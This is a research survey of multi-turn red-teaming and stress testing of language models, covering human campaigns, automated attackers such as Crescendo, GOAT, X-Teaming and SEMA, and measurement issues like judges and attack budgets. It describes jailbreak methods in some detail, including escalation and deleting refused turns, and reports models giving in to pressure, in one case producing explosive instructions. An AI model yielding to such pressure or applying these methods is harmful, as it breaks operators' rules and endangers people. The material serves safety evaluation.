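# Multi-turn red-teaming and automated stress testing of language models

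## What multi-turn red-teaming and stress testing measure

Multi-turn red-teaming and stress testing check whether a language model keeps to its rules over a whole conversation. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and businesses that use the models add rules of their own. The simplest way to check a rule is to send one forbidden request and see whether the model refuses, but a model that refuses at first may comply later in the same conversation. In red-teaming, a person or a program plays the adversary and searches for a way to make the model fail. In a stress test, researchers apply planned pressure and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

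The target is the model being tested, and the attacker is the person or model that writes the user's messages in an adversarial conversation. A turn is one user message and the target's reply. A multi-turn attack is an attempt to obtain a prohibited response through several connected messages.

The running example is an online shop whose assistant is built on a language model. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery; after that, the assistant may offer only a repair. A customer whose kettle arrived 45 days ago asks for a refund. Researchers test similar systems. The retail assistant in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), for example, is told never to override policy or invent discounts, but also to leave the customer satisfied. A persistent customer can appeal to the second instruction to press the assistant to break the first.

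### Why one refusal does not settle later behaviour

A language model computes each reply from the text it receives, which normally includes the whole conversation so far. An earlier refusal therefore reaches the model as part of that text, not as a decision it carries forward. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the standard interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history with every request (a newer option lets Anthropic's servers keep it for a few minutes). The developer can also write the earlier replies in that history instead of using the model's own.

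The notation in Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, makes the dependence explicit. At turn t the attacker sends a message q_t. The history H_(t-1) contains all earlier messages and replies. The target M produces the reply r_t:

r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1))

The new message and reply then join the history, which becomes H_t. A judge assigns a score e_t for how far the reply alone, or the whole conversation, fulfils the prohibited goal. The history is empty at the first turn, so a single-message test observes the target only in that condition, not with the history it will have when it receives the customer's fifth message.

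Conversation history alone can change how often a model complies with a request. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave nine models 60 mild requests, each for a negative opinion about some class of institution, and varied only what came before them. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when the request opened the conversation, 65.8% when it followed a larger version meant to draw a refusal, and 10.8% when it followed a harmless factual question on the same topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% after the larger request. So a refusal in the history can make the next refusal less likely or more likely, depending on the model. The gains also depended on the kind of request. When Jordan repeated the experiment on six models with requests they had sometimes refused in public benchmarks, many of them for usable instructions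 or text, no model became significantly more compliant.

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the earlier turns of a conversation while keeping the final message fixed. They tested older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 (both from 2024). Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier turns without changing their content, cut the history short, or inserted a refusal. A refusal lowered compliance most when it came late in the conversation or replaced the opening.

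These experiments show that conversation history matters, but they don't measure how often a model complies after an ordinary first refusal. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) measured this in a medical setting. In each of its 500 three-turn scenarios, a seriously ill user announces a plan to self-treat, asks for guidance on medication, and then follows up twice. Across eight models, 2,915 conversations began with a safe reply, and 61.4% of those went on to include unsafe advice. The rate was 24.4% for Grok 4.3 and 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

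In Jamil and Schmitt's test, models that gave safer first replies mostly stayed safer in later turns (the rank correlation was 0.81), with some large exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%) but then gave in more often (96.2% against 70.9%). *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a study of conversations in which users clarify what they want, also found that the safety of the first reply helped to predict the safety of the conversation, but that a flat refusal at the first turn brought no lasting advantage.

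### Four parts of gradual pressure

Gradual pressure is pressure that builds across turns. It has four parts, which are worth distinguishing because a test can contain one without the others.

The simplest tactic is persistence, where the customer asks again after the assistant refuses. The customer may change the wording, for example by asking what the shop usually does for people in this position, but the request stays the same, and the next message doesn't depend on the assistant's reply. Jamil and Schmitt's follow-ups work this way. One recasts the request as a general educational question, another asks what somebody else in the same situation would take, and every model receives identical messages.

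In escalation, the request itself grows. The customer first asks for an explanation of the returns policy, which anyone can get, then for a small credit for the inconvenience, and finally for the full refund. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. Jordan's experiment instead went from a large request to a smaller one, so a later request can change the outcome without being larger than an earlier one.

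An adaptive attacker uses the target's replies to choose its next message. For example, if the assistant mentions that a supervisor can waive the limit when a parcel arrives late, the customer's next message reports a late parcel. Here q_t depends on r_(t-1), so two targets that reply differently will receive different messages. A fixed schedule instead sets the sequence of pressure in advance. Zhang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "online" attacks, which compose each message based on the conversation so far, and "offline" attacks, which plan the sequence before the first message.

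Accumulation requires no further effort from the customer. If the assistant wrote at turn 3 that an exception "seems fair", without granting one, that sentence is still in the history at turn 6, when the customer merely asks to go ahead. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) suggests that this may explain the decline in safety it records, because once a model has begun to accommodate a harmful goal, its own earlier replies may make further compliance more likely, even if the later messages are less openly adversarial.

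That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from ordinary transcripts, because a conversation that goes wrong usually contains persistence and escalation as well. To isolate accumulation, a researcher has to change the history and keep the last message the same, as Li and colleagues did. They also ran their attack on Llama 3 8B without any history, as a series of unconnected requests. Its success rate dropped by 25.5%, more than when they removed any other component. However, the attack replaced the target's refusals with neutral text before the next turn, which a developer who controls the history can do but a customer using the shop's chat window cannot.

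### The question behind each method

A red team tests whether it can find a failure. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search, by dedicated people or teams, for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The red team may try anything against the shop's assistant, such as a sad story, a claim that the manager has already agreed, or forty polite messages in a row. One forbidden refund is enough to show that the assistant can fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming in this role as a type of "existence proof". A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret, because a more skilful attacker, or the same one with another week, might have succeeded.

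The stress test comes from engineering. IEEE's explanatory page *Stress Test* describes pushing a component or program beyond its normal operating conditions to map the margin between normal operation and failure. Machine-learning researchers adopted the term with a somewhat different meaning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses it for evaluations that probe a model with specially designed inputs, including tests of whether a particular change to an input alters the output in an unexpected way. Conversational stress tests combine elements of both meanings by measuring how a model's behaviour changes under specified pressure.

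To stress test the shop's assistant, a researcher might write a conversation of six customer messages, then a second version that adds a stressor (a defined kind of pressure, such as urgency) to each message. The researcher runs each version a hundred times and compares how often the assistant grants the refund. Another team can repeat the test next month on a new model. The comparison can be informative even if the assistant never grants the refund, for example if it stops explaining the rule under urgency and begins to hint at exceptions. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its framework from red-teaming on these grounds, describing red-teaming as an exploratory attempt to discover harmful outputs and its own method as a controlled process with predefined categories of stress.

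A fixed schedule will miss a failure that only appears when the customer picks up on the remark about late parcels. An adaptive attacker may find it, but then each target faces a slightly different test. Jamil and Schmitt raise this problem with earlier medical benchmarks. If the pressure and the dialogue change together, a failure may reflect either the strength of the attack or the target's inability to keep to a limit it has already set. They acknowledge that their fixed messages reduce the problem but don't remove it, because each model's first reply stays in its history and the conversations diverge from there.

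Many tools combine adaptive search with controlled variation. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop with a written policy, a database and 33 tools that the assistant can use. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, without the approval that the policy requires. A model plays the customer, using a cover story and a list of tactics, and adapts its attack by reading each reply before writing the next message. The benchmark also varies the delivery while keeping the facts and rules fixed, with polite and commanding versions of each task and with the request spread over fewer or more messages. It matches each attack with at least one legitimate request, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account, so that an assistant cannot look safe by refusing everybody.

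Tests also differ in what the attacker knows. The customer in TACT-Bench cannot see the shop's policy. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) gave their attacking system knowledge of the policy, making it a better-informed opponent than most shops will face.

### Judge, budget and attack success rate

The judge is the person, model or rule that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. In the refund case, checking whether the assistant issued a refund is not enough, because it might refuse the refund but issue store credit for the same amount. Hashemi Rad and colleagues rely mainly on the shop's records. They count a conversation as a failure if the assistant called a forbidden tool or if the database at the end does not match the correct outcome. An assistant therefore also fails if it resists the customer but is then overly cautious and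 refuses a remedy that the policy allows. A judge that looked only for forbidden refunds would miss this failure.

When the judge is a model, its errors affect the result. Jamil and Schmitt used GPT-4o as the judge and had two physicians label a sample of 400 conversations. The judge and the physicians agreed on 94.3% of replies, but their labels gave different rates of conversations turning unsafe. Of the conversations in the sample that began safely, 54.7% later turned unsafe according to the judge's labels and 60.1% according to the physicians'.

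The budget is the number of turns, retries, restarts and strategies the attacker may use. The attack success rate is the share of test goals, or of conversations, in which the judge records a failure. The two ways of counting can give very different figures. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, whereas the published rates reflect the share of goals the attacker reached, as each study defined "reached".

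Some invented numbers show the effect of the budget. Take 100 forbidden goals, each a different thing that the shop's rules prohibit, and suppose that any single conversation has a 5% chance of success for each of them. With one conversation per goal, the attacker can expect to reach 5 goals, a rate of 5%. Now allow ten separate conversations per goal and count the goal as reached if any of them succeeds. If p is the chance of success in one conversation and K the number of conversations, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

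1 − (1 − p)^K

which here is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The target is the same and the attacker is no cleverer. Counted by conversation, the rate would still be 5%, with about 50 successes in 1,000.

The size of the jump depends on how the target's failures are spread across the goals. Let A be the first target and B a hypothetical target that fails half the time on ten of the goals and never on the other ninety.

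| Conversations allowed per goal | Target A: 5% chance on every goal | Target B: 50% chance on ten goals, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |

The two targets look identical with one conversation per goal, but A looks nine times worse with fifty. The relevant figure depends on the threat. The first row suits a shop whose customers try once and give up, and the last row suits one whose customers can open as many chats as they like. A success rate is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without its budget. In real comparisons, Zhang and colleagues found that changing the budget or the judge was enough to change how the tested attacks ranked.

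Extra turns within one conversation also give the attacker more chances, but the formula above does not cover them because it assumes independent attempts, and the turns of a conversation share a history. Researchers instead need to estimate the hazard at each turn, which is the chance that the model fails at that turn if it has not failed earlier.

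## Red-teaming by people

A human red-teaming session starts with a brief that states what counts as a failure, what is off limits and how long the session lasts. For the shop's assistant, the brief might give the tester half an hour to get a refund on an order past the 30-day limit, using only the chat window. The tester sends a message, reads the reply and decides what to try next, such as rephrasing the request, changing the story or starting a new chat. If they think they have succeeded, they submit the conversation, and a careful organiser has somebody else check it.

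These arrangements vary widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some briefs did not define a harmful reply, while others listed categories with criteria for each. The researchers then had a language model rewrite five briefs for human testers into 45 versions and gave each version to the same automated attacker. Briefs that contained examples of harm led to more successful attacks, while briefs that defined the harm led to fewer. The effect on human testers may be larger or smaller, but comparisons of success rates should take the briefs into account.

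*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early large campaign by Anthropic, which collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers on models that are now very old. Workers picked a topic and tried to make the assistant "behave badly". At each turn they saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. The interface prompted workers for four turns, and most conversations lasted between one and four. Workers rated their own success and reported succeeding about 35% of the time on average.

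Other people often disagreed with those ratings. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, agreement on a five-point scale of success was 0.32, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement only to 0.49. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so a campaign with hundreds of testers may largely reflect the habits of a few dozen. A few workers also reused one template with different words to earn more per hour.

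### The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks study

A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to break its safety rules. By 2024, researchers had reported that automated jailbreaks rarely succeeded against several defences, with success rates close to zero, but nearly all of those attacks consisted of a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI and UC Berkeley (2024) had experienced testers try to jailbreak models with specialised defences, to see whether the defences would also work in a conversation with a person.

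The red-teamers tested four defences on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Two of them, RR and CYGNET, intervene in the model's internal activations to interrupt a harmful answer. LAT trains the model while disturbing those activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun to comply. The red-teamers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of requests that a model should refuse.

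Most of the testers had already red-teamed at least three leading language models before release. They worked through a chat interface, with no view of the model's internals and no way to edit its earlier replies. They could take as many turns as they liked and choose among three settings for how random the replies were. Each behaviour went through the following steps:

1. One tester had up to 30 minutes to obtain the harmful answer, and then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful.
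2. If the attempt was only partly successful, a second tester started from scratch without seeing the first one's work.
3. A reviewer checked every attempt that a tester rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried again, and a second reviewer checked that result.
4. GPT-4o, acting as the final judge, could reject a conversation that the reviewers had accepted but could not rescue one that they had turned down.

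For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks on the three open defences and counted a behaviour as elicited if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Gap | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 43.4 points | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 65.4 points | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 19.6 points | 12.6 minutes |
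| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0%, from an earlier paper | not comparable | 16.5 minutes |

CYGNET was closed, so the team took its automated figures from the paper that introduced it, which may have used a different system prompt. The often-quoted gap of 19 to 65 points therefore covers only three defences.

A separate experiment tested a model whose developers had tried to erase its hazardous biological knowledge. The 30-minute limit was too short for testers with no training in the field, so the team removed it and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. On 43 questions, people's success rate at recovering the knowledge was 25.6 points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

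The team published the successful attacks as a dataset of 537 conversations containing 2,912 user messages, an average of about 5.4 per conversation. It left out many conversations on biological, chemical and cyber topics and removed all of the models' replies.

### What the comparison cannot show

Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a one-to-one comparison, or as proof that people are the better attackers. The human testers had several turns and a time limit, while the automated programs had one turn and a limit on computation or steps. Two of the six programs could also read the model's weights, which no human tester could do. The human work cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently.

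The main difficulty is that the kind of attacker and the number of turns changed together. To separate their effects, the team would have needed people restricted to one message or programs allowed to hold a conversation, and the study had neither. Of the successful HarmBench conversations, 91.62% took more than one turn, but nobody had asked the testers to be brief, and some might have succeeded with one well-made message if they had been limited to one.

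The judging also differed, though this probably made the gap look smaller. A human attack counted as a success only if the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o all agreed, while an automated attack needed agreement from only GPT-4o and one person. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the human conversations that reviewers had accepted.

The study does establish, more narrowly, that a low score against single-message attacks did not mean a defence would hold in conversation, which was useful to know at the time. Such scores were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger. Automated attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against RR and LAT (8.3% and 10.0%), but people's success rate was about 24 percentage points higher against LAT than against RR.

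Later work has weakened the broader belief that people are better at red-teaming than automated methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) still stated that humans consistently outperform automated methods in evaluations of leading models. In July 2026, *GPT-Red*, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, reported the opposite for one kind of attack. The researchers trained an attacking model with about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, then tested it on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. It found working attacks in more of the scenarios than the human competitors had. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack.

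That competition concerned indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in something the target will read, such as a web page or a file. This is rather different from a shop customer persuading the assistant over six messages. The result shows that people no longer set the upper limit for red-teaming in general, but the competition didn't repeat the 2024 comparison. That would require automated attackers that can hold a conversation, which the next section covers.

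### Exercises with a published design, 2025 and 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot called ARIA in late 2024 and published the results a year later. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were deliberately harmless. A television guide had to avoid spoilers, a meal planner had to respect dietary restrictions, and a travel planner had to stick to real places and routes. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, so members of the public could attack the system without anyone handling such information.

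In NIST's report (2025), each application went through scripted prompts, red-teaming and ordinary use by volunteers. Under the report's instructions, an application failed if it released what the rules prohibited or withheld what they permitted. Afterwards the red-teamers filled in a questionnaire on how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and whether they had changed strategy.

In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) turned part of the data into risk scores, using 196 annotated sessions and the opinions of 51 red-teamers and 19 ordinary users. People made all the judgements. The scores below are for one item, whether the application broke its rules, and run from 0 (best) to 10 (worst).

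| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

Red-teaming produced higher (worse) scores than ordinary use for all three applications, as intended, but for the meal planner a fixed list of prompts produced even higher ones. Greenberg and colleagues attribute the planner's high scores on that list to small samples, and they warn against ranking the models because the method does not yet account for uncertainty. The scores are not success rates, so they cannot be compared with the 2024 percentages.

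*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online red-teaming round that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. The organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second, in-person event at a security conference in October 2024, where two teams attacked office software from four suppliers. Around the same time, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held a challenge on cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. Broad recruitment brings in knowledge that a specialist team may lack, such as what counts as an insult in another language, but it also makes the testers' skill hard to hold constant.

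Paid exercises can measure effort more closely. *IH-Challenge* (2026) tested whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them, as the shop's assistant must. The team hired 127 remote workers in the United States, offered bounties and let them refine their attacks. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini, averaging about 33 attempts per task. Against a version trained to resist such conflicts, they succeeded on 11.7%, despite averaging about 52 attempts. Adding a monitor that checks the model's output reduced this to 7.1%.

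Counted by attempt instead of by task, the first two rates were 1.5% and 0.4%, which shows how much persistence each success took.

Other organisers set a harder goal or used a different incentive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) asked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy for getting detailed answers to eight different harmful questions. A model graded each answer against a list of key points taken from what an unprotected model would say. The amount of effort was partly an estimate, because participants reported their own working time and the team's count of attack messages left out anyone whose messages rarely triggered a refusal, since they might have been using the free access for something else. In the competition run for *The Attacker Moves Second*, people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges and could see the target's reasoning and tool use, which an ordinary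 customer would not see.

### A single case of 25 turns

Some human red-teaming is published as an account of a single conversation. Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, published by the security firm in May 2026, reports that a tester spent about 25 turns with Claude Sonnet 4.5, flattering it, misleading it about which of its replies had appeared on the screen, and inviting it to explore its own limits. The tester says they never directly requested prohibited material. According to the account, the model proposed topics, the tester encouraged it to continue, and the replies became more detailed until one contained instructions for an explosive.

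If the account is accurate, it shows that the model could fail seriously. It doesn't show how often, because it covers one conversation and omits how many others failed. The tester blames passages in Anthropic's published guidance for Claude about treating the model with respect. Checking that explanation would require running the conversation many times with and without the flattery. Mindgard has a commercial interest in the subject, and its article ends by urging businesses to test their AI systems continuously.

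### How much of gradual pressure people cover

People can apply all four parts of gradual pressure without any special design. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* advises testers to use prompts that build on each other and gradually lead the application towards a failure. Its measures include the number of turns per successful attack.

Li, Han and colleagues collected comments from their testers in an optional survey. One tester found that DERTA sometimes complied when they repeated a request. Another led CYGNET through harmless questions towards a harmful one, and thought the model became more likely to comply once it had raised the subject itself. With RR and LAT, the conversation history tended to make attacks harder. After RR had produced one garbled reply, the rest of the conversation was useless, and testers had to restart or branch off from an earlier point. Once LAT had refused,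 it was hard to get it to comply again. These comments are impressions, but they fit the experiments described earlier, in which a refusal in the history made some models more compliant and others less.

Human testers don't apply pressure in known amounts. One tester may spend five turns building trust with the shop's assistant, and another may threaten a bad review at turn 2. If the second tester gets the refund, the cause may be the threat, its wording, or luck. Repeating the session exactly is nearly impossible, because the tester has learned from the first attempt and the assistant's replies will differ. Another team can send the published user messages to a new model, but those messages are fixed and were written in response to replies that the new model never gave.

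Keeping only the successful attacks also makes it harder to study when models fail. Suppose a dataset contains 20 conversations in which the assistant granted the refund at turn 5. If 40 conversations had reached that turn without a failure, the hazard, or chance of failure at that turn, is 50%. If 400 had, it is 5%. Without the unsuccessful attempts, the 537 published conversations can show which approaches worked but not whether the risk rises as a conversation goes on.

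Some exercises do keep failed attacks. Ganguli and colleagues released them along with the successful ones, and *IH-Challenge* counted every attempt. Even then, the testers decide when to stop. Someone who senses that the attack won't work gives up at turn 4, while someone who has just won a small concession keeps going. The conversations that reach turn 8 are therefore mostly the promising ones, and the assistant's failure rate among them will be higher than if every tester had continued to the end.

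## Automated attackers that search for a failure

An automated attacker does the work of a human tester, but a program decides when to press on, try again or give up. One language model usually writes the messages and another judges the replies. Zhang and colleagues break such attacks into five parts:

- The strategy sets the general approach, such as a persona or a route from harmless questions to the forbidden one.
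- Generation turns the strategy into the next message.
- The judge scores the target's reply.
- Flow control decides whether to advance to the next turn, retry the current one, restart from an earlier point or stop.
- Refinement rewrites a message that flow control has sent back for another try.

In the notation of the first section, flow control is a rule C that picks an action a_t from the conversation so far and the judge's latest score:

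a_t = C(H_t, e_t)

### One run of the loop

Suppose the goal is a refund for the 45-day-old kettle. The judge scores each reply from 1 (no progress) to 5 (refund issued), and the attacker may use six turns and three retries. Its strategy is to begin with general questions and work towards an exception. A run might go like this:

1. The attacker asks how returns work, and the assistant explains the policy. The judge gives a 1, but the assistant has not refused anything, so flow control advances.
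2. The attacker asks whether the 30-day limit ever varies. The assistant mentions that a supervisor can waive it when a parcel arrives late. The score rises to 2, and flow control advances.
3. The attacker asks outright for the refund and the assistant refuses. The score drops to 1, so flow control orders a retry. The program deletes the refused exchange from the history, and refinement turns the demand into a question about how the shop records late parcels. The assistant answers, and the score rises to 3.
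4. The attacker reports a late parcel and asks the assistant to apply the waiver. The assistant issues the refund, the judge gives a 5, and flow control stops the run.

The run took four turns and five queries. A query is any message the attacker sends, including those the program later deletes. If the score had stayed at 1 for several turns, flow control might have restarted with a different story.

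A customer in the shop's chat window normally cannot delete an exchange and would have to open a new chat.

### Four designs from 2024 and 2025

The Crescendo attack (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*) opens with a general question related to the forbidden topic, then escalates by repeatedly asking the model to build on something it has just written. The user's messages seldom state the goal, so a filter that checks only those messages has little to detect.

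An experiment with one example on Llama 2 70B shows how much compliance can depend on earlier turns. The conversation had three messages and ended with a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. The researchers estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would open with "Sure" rather than "I". The estimate was 99.9% with both earlier turns, 17.3% without the opening turn, and less than 1% when the last message named the word instead of referring back to it. The last request was nearly the same each time.

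Russinovich and colleagues then automated the method, with GPT-4 as both attacker and judge. Each run allowed ten rounds. After a refusal, the program deleted the exchange from the target's history and tried another wording, up to ten times. In manual tests, the researchers did this by editing their messages in ChatGPT and Gemini, so ordinary users can sometimes do it too. The main test used 50 requests from AdvBench, an early collection of harmful requests, with ten independent runs for each. On average, 56.2% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. If a request counts as successful when any of its ten runs succeeded, the figures rise to 98% and 100%. In a separate test on 15 tasks and five models, the quickest successful run for most tasks took fewer than five turns.

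The GPT-4 judge sometimes assessed a reply as fulfilling the task but refused to mark it as a success because the content broke safety rules. The team added a second judge to catch such contradictions.

Crescendo is also relevant to the 2024 comparison by Li, Han and colleagues, in which only the human attackers could hold a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated Crescendo attacks, with up to ten turns and ten deletions, succeeded 54.2% of the time against a model with circuit breakers, the same type of defence as RR. In earlier work, single-message attacks on circuit breakers succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The goals and judges differed, but the gap suggests that much of the human advantage came from having a conversation. The 54.2% figure calls for some caution because the model judges did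 not always apply the researchers' definition of success, and the researchers repeated five attacks by hand to check them.

GOAT, from Meta, chooses among known techniques instead of always using the same approach. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker model descriptions of seven techniques, such as setting up a hypothetical scenario, giving the target a role to play, or burying the request among harmless tasks. Before each message, the attacker writes down its observations about the last reply, the conversation's progress and the technique it will try next. The team capped conversations at five turns to fit within the text limit of the smallest target.

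On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection, GOAT drew an unsafe reply within ten conversations for 97% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. GOAT runs each conversation to its limit without a judge in the loop, and a separate judge then checks every reply. Pavlova and colleagues also reran Crescendo with the same five-turn cap and found GOAT more successful against every model. However, the short cap favours GOAT, because Crescendo builds up slowly and needed more turns to reach its peak.

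In *Foot-In-The-Door*, Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) planned the escalation in advance. An assistant model writes 12 requests that rise from harmless to forbidden. When the target refuses one, the program deletes that request and checks the last reply that wasn't a refusal. If that reply did what the attacker asked, the program inserts a request of intermediate severity. In the shop, an attacker who had won a small credit but not the full refund would next ask for half. If the reply was too cautious, the program instead points out that it doesn't match the request and asks the target to revise it.

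The method reached 94% of goals on JailbreakBench and 91% on HarmBench, averaged over seven models, with three attempts per request and an average of 16 queries. GPT-4o was the most resistant, with attack success rates of 88% and 84%. The method is only partly adaptive because the main sequence is set before the conversation starts and the program departs from it only after a refusal.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents. A planner writes many different plans for each goal, each with a persona, a context and a path from neutral topics to the forbidden one. An attacker follows a plan while reading the replies, a verifier scores each reply from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrites the message if the score falls. If a plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it. The attack stops at the first score of 5.

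In the main test on HarmBench, which allowed up to seven turns, attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3. Successful attacks took about four turns. The widely quoted 96.2% success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from a larger budget of 50 plans and ten turns per conversation. With the same budget, the success rate against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 67.9%.

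Rahman and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B that had been safety-trained on conversations from an earlier attacker, ActorAttack. ActorAttack succeeded against this model only 21.4% of the time, compared with 91.8% for X-Teaming. A low success rate for one attacker is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against another, particularly if the model was trained on the first attacker's conversations. A greater variety of plans also made attacks more successful. On the same model, success rose from 70.7% with ten plans per goal to 97.6% with 40, but did not rise further with 50.

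### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

The attackers above are mostly general-purpose models with instructions. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trained one for the job. They first fine-tuned a small model on its own output so that it would write attack plans instead of refusing. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many plans, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kinds that scored well. A plan contains every message of the conversation. During training, a program sends the messages to a practice target one by one, and a judge scores only the final reply:

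R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. Alignment measures how well the reply answers the original goal, risk how harmful it is, and detail how specific it is. The alignment term lowers the reward when a conversation drifts from the forbidden goal to something harmless. For example, using invented scores, one plan for the refund ends in a long explanation of consumer law, with risk 0.2 and detail 0.8 but alignment of only 0.1, so its reward is 0.05. Another ends in a brief promise of a refund, with risk 0.6, detail 0.4 and alignment 0.9, so its reward is 0.45. Risk and detail add up to 1 in both cases, so the difference in reward comes entirely from alignment.

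Removing the alignment penalty lowered average attack success from 67.5% to 50.4%. When the researchers rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, so the targets refused nothing and no attack succeeded.

In the main test, with one attempt per goal, SEMA's attack success rate averaged 80.1% on AdvBench and 75.0% on HarmBench across Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. The HarmBench figure is a better estimate of performance on new goals, because SEMA's training used 80% of AdvBench. GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model, was more resistant, but the measured rate depended on how success was judged. On AdvBench, it was 62.7% when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, 57.7% with HarmBench's classifier and 36.0% with a stricter model judge.

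SEMA never reads the target's replies, so in this report's terms it follows a fixed schedule written by a model. Its success rates are high, so an attacker can break these targets without adapting. Feng and colleagues also reran the older attackers and reported much lower AdvBench averages, including 39.9% for Crescendo, 36.0% for X-Teaming, 22.6% for GOAT and 21.1% for Foot-in-the-Door. Those figures understate what an adaptive attacker can do, because the older attackers composed their messages in conversation with GPT-4.1 mini (GPT-4o for X-Teaming), and the other targets received messages written in response to another model's replies. Against GPT-4.1 mini itself, SEMA's lead over Crescendo was smaller but still large, at 83.3% to 48.5%.

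The researchers tested SEMA with limits of one, three, five, seven and ten turns, and seven worked best. They suspect that the 3-billion-parameter attacker in this experiment was too weak to write ten good messages, so the drop at ten may not mean that target models resist attacks better in long conversations.

### Fixed phases and a jury

An attacker that improvises may take a different path each time, which makes it hard to tell which part of the attack worked. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, July 2026) gives every attack the same five phases. The attacker explores what the target can do, provokes a refusal, points out an inconsistency between the two, recasts the request as a legitimate task, and finally asks for the complete answer. Each phase has its own goal and turn limit. A separate model call rates every reply for refusal, cooperation and how much prohibited content it discloses.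 If disclosure passes a threshold, the attacker skips to the last phase.

Within a phase, the program chooses from a library of 31 techniques. It favours those that have worked before but gives extra weight to those it has rarely tried. Three models from different families then judge the reply. One grades it against a checklist, a second challenges the grades and a third defends them, and after two rounds a majority decides each item. An attack is a lenient success if the reply meets at least one of three critical items and a strict success if it meets all three. These items are whether the answer is complete, contains real values and gives steps a person could follow.

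The six targets included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all released before 2026. The team attacked each target with seven goals, making 42 attacks per run, and did three runs with each attack capped at 15 turns.

| Run | Lenient success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 66.7% |
| B | 97.6% | 69.0% |
| C | 97.6% | 78.6% |

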